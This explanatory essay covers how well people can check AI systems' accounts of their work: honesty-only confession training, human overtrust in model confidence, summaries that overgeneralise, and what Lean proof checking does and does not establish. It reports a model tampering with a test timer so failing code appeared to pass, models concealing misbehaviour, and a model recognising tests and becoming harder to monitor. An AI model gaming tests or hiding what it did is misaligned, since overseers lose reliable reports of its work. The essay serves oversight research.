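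The method rewards the model's original answer and its confession separately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a model earns 1 point for code that appears to pass a test, but only because it tampered with the test. If it lost the point for admitting this, training would teach it not to admit tampering. Joglekar and colleagues score the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. The model keeps its first point and can earn another by admitting that it tampered with the test.

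This removes the penalty for honesty, but a model could still get a good score by lying convincingly. The researchers assume that telling the truth is usually the easier way to satisfy the grader. That seems plausible for obvious misconduct, because a cover story has to be consistent with everything else the grader can see. It is less plausible when the grader has no independent record of what the model did. A false claim to have looked for duplicates might then score as well as a true one.

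Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, to confess its misbehaviour, then tested it on kinds of task that the training had not included. In one example, the model had to write code that would finish within an impossibly short time. It tampered with the timer so that the code appeared to succeed, then admitted this in its confession. In 11 of 12 sets of tests, it confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, partly because it had often confessed when asked even before then.

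Across these tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it does not mean that the model confessed to more than 95% of its misbehaviour. The model would have hidden 11% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%. To judge how far to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour, a user needs to know how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it conceals this.

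The researchers attribute most of the missed confessions to honest error. A model may fail to report a false answer because it did not detect the mistake, or may report that it followed an instruction it had misunderstood. Models also sometimes confess to breaking an ambiguous instruction that they arguably obeyed. These results come from the company that developed the method, which reveals misbehaviour but does not stop it.

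A confession could still be more useful to the hospital researcher than an ordinary reply. If the assistant listed "make sure the data are sound" as an implied instruction and wrote that it had not looked for repeated patient numbers, she would know what to check. A confession that mentioned no problems would be weaker evidence, because the assistant might have looked and found none, or it might never have thought of duplicates, like the Chinese investigators who sincerely said their trials were randomised.

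### Why users believe too much

A system that can estimate how likely it is to be wrong is of little help if users can't tell. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers could also estimate each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers.

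They compared the two in two ways. The first, which they call the calibration gap, concerns whether stated confidence matches the proportion of answers that are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each answer in a set but gets only 60% right is overconfident by 20 points. The second, the discrimination gap, concerns whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Someone who gave every answer in that set 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

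People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. They treated fluent detail as a sign of careful work, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's own confidence, both gaps shrank. A user can learn something from "I am not sure" if the model produces such phrases mainly when it is likely to be wrong. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately. But the effect of length is a finding about readers, so a better model might not remove it.

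Even if an assistant is well calibrated, the hospital researcher cannot tell from its confidence whether it looked for duplicates in this file. It might be 90% confident that the effect holds because 90% of its similar analyses turn out to be right.

### Summaries that drop a study's limits

People also use AI systems to summarize research, and a summary can leave out the details that show what the researchers checked. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, also from 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts and looked for conclusions broader than the originals supported.

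In the hospital example, a careful paper might report that at one hospital, patients whom nurses called were less likely to return within a month. A summary might reduce this to the claim that calls from nurses keep patients out of hospital. That presents a past result about one group as a general fact, and it sounds like advice to start making calls. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't see the details that would lead her to ask whether her own patients are similar.

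Most of the models wrote summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, at least among those available in early 2025. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

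An odds ratio can make this difference sound larger than it is. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, less than three times as many. The models' percentage would be nearly five times the human one only if such generalisations were rare. Either way, the difference is large enough that a reader should check the original before relying on a summary for a decision.

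Companies' own summaries can also omit qualifications. In the system card for Astra, the opening summary of the alignment results refers readers to the limitations that arise when a model recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page with nearly the same text, reports that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol but omits the reference to those limitations. It does warn that Astra has become harder to monitor, but someone who read only the overview might not think to ask whether Astra had recognised the simulation.

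### What a machine-checked proof rules out

In mathematics, a reader sometimes does not have to rely on the system's account of its work or on a person's assessment of it, because a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check the proof. The author writes the theorem and the steps of its proof in a formal language. The proof assistant's small core program, called the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if a step is missing or invalid.

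A proof that passes Lean's kernel is very strong evidence against certain errors. Unless the kernel itself is faulty, the proof cannot contain a step that merely looked convincing, a missed case or a slip in a long calculation. Lean does allow an author to mark a gap with a placeholder or add an extra axiom, but readers can have the software list every assumption on which a theorem depends. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so even a system that had invented hundreds of imaginary checks could not use those claims to get a faulty proof accepted.

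The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author says it means in words. Suppose someone claims that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result. This is false, since 3 − 5 is −2. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting them gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the author writes the claim about natural numbers, Lean will accept a correct proof that the result is never less than 0, but that proof does not establish the claim about ordinary subtraction.

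Conditions that nothing can satisfy cause a similar problem. Any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is true, because none exist. If an author accidentally gives a theorem contradictory conditions, Lean can verify a proof of almost any conclusion. In advanced mathematics, the mistake may lie deep inside a definition, where it is much harder to notice.

These limits apply to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, which were written by a model it had not released. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors.

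A mathematician who wants to rely on a manuscript that has no Lean proof has to check the whole argument or wait for someone else to do so. There are 722 such manuscripts, so checking them all could take specialists a long time. OpenAI's reputation does little to help with any single manuscript, because even if 95% of the unformalised results were correct, a reader would not know which 5% were wrong.

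If there is a Lean proof, she can rely on the kernel to check the steps and concentrate on the statement. She needs to read the formal theorem and any new definitions it uses, and decide whether it expresses the result the manuscript claims. This usually takes far less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. A useful test is to ask a specialist who has not seen the manuscript to write out the formal statement in ordinary language. If the specialist's version differs from the manuscript's claim, the proof may be valid and still not support the result.
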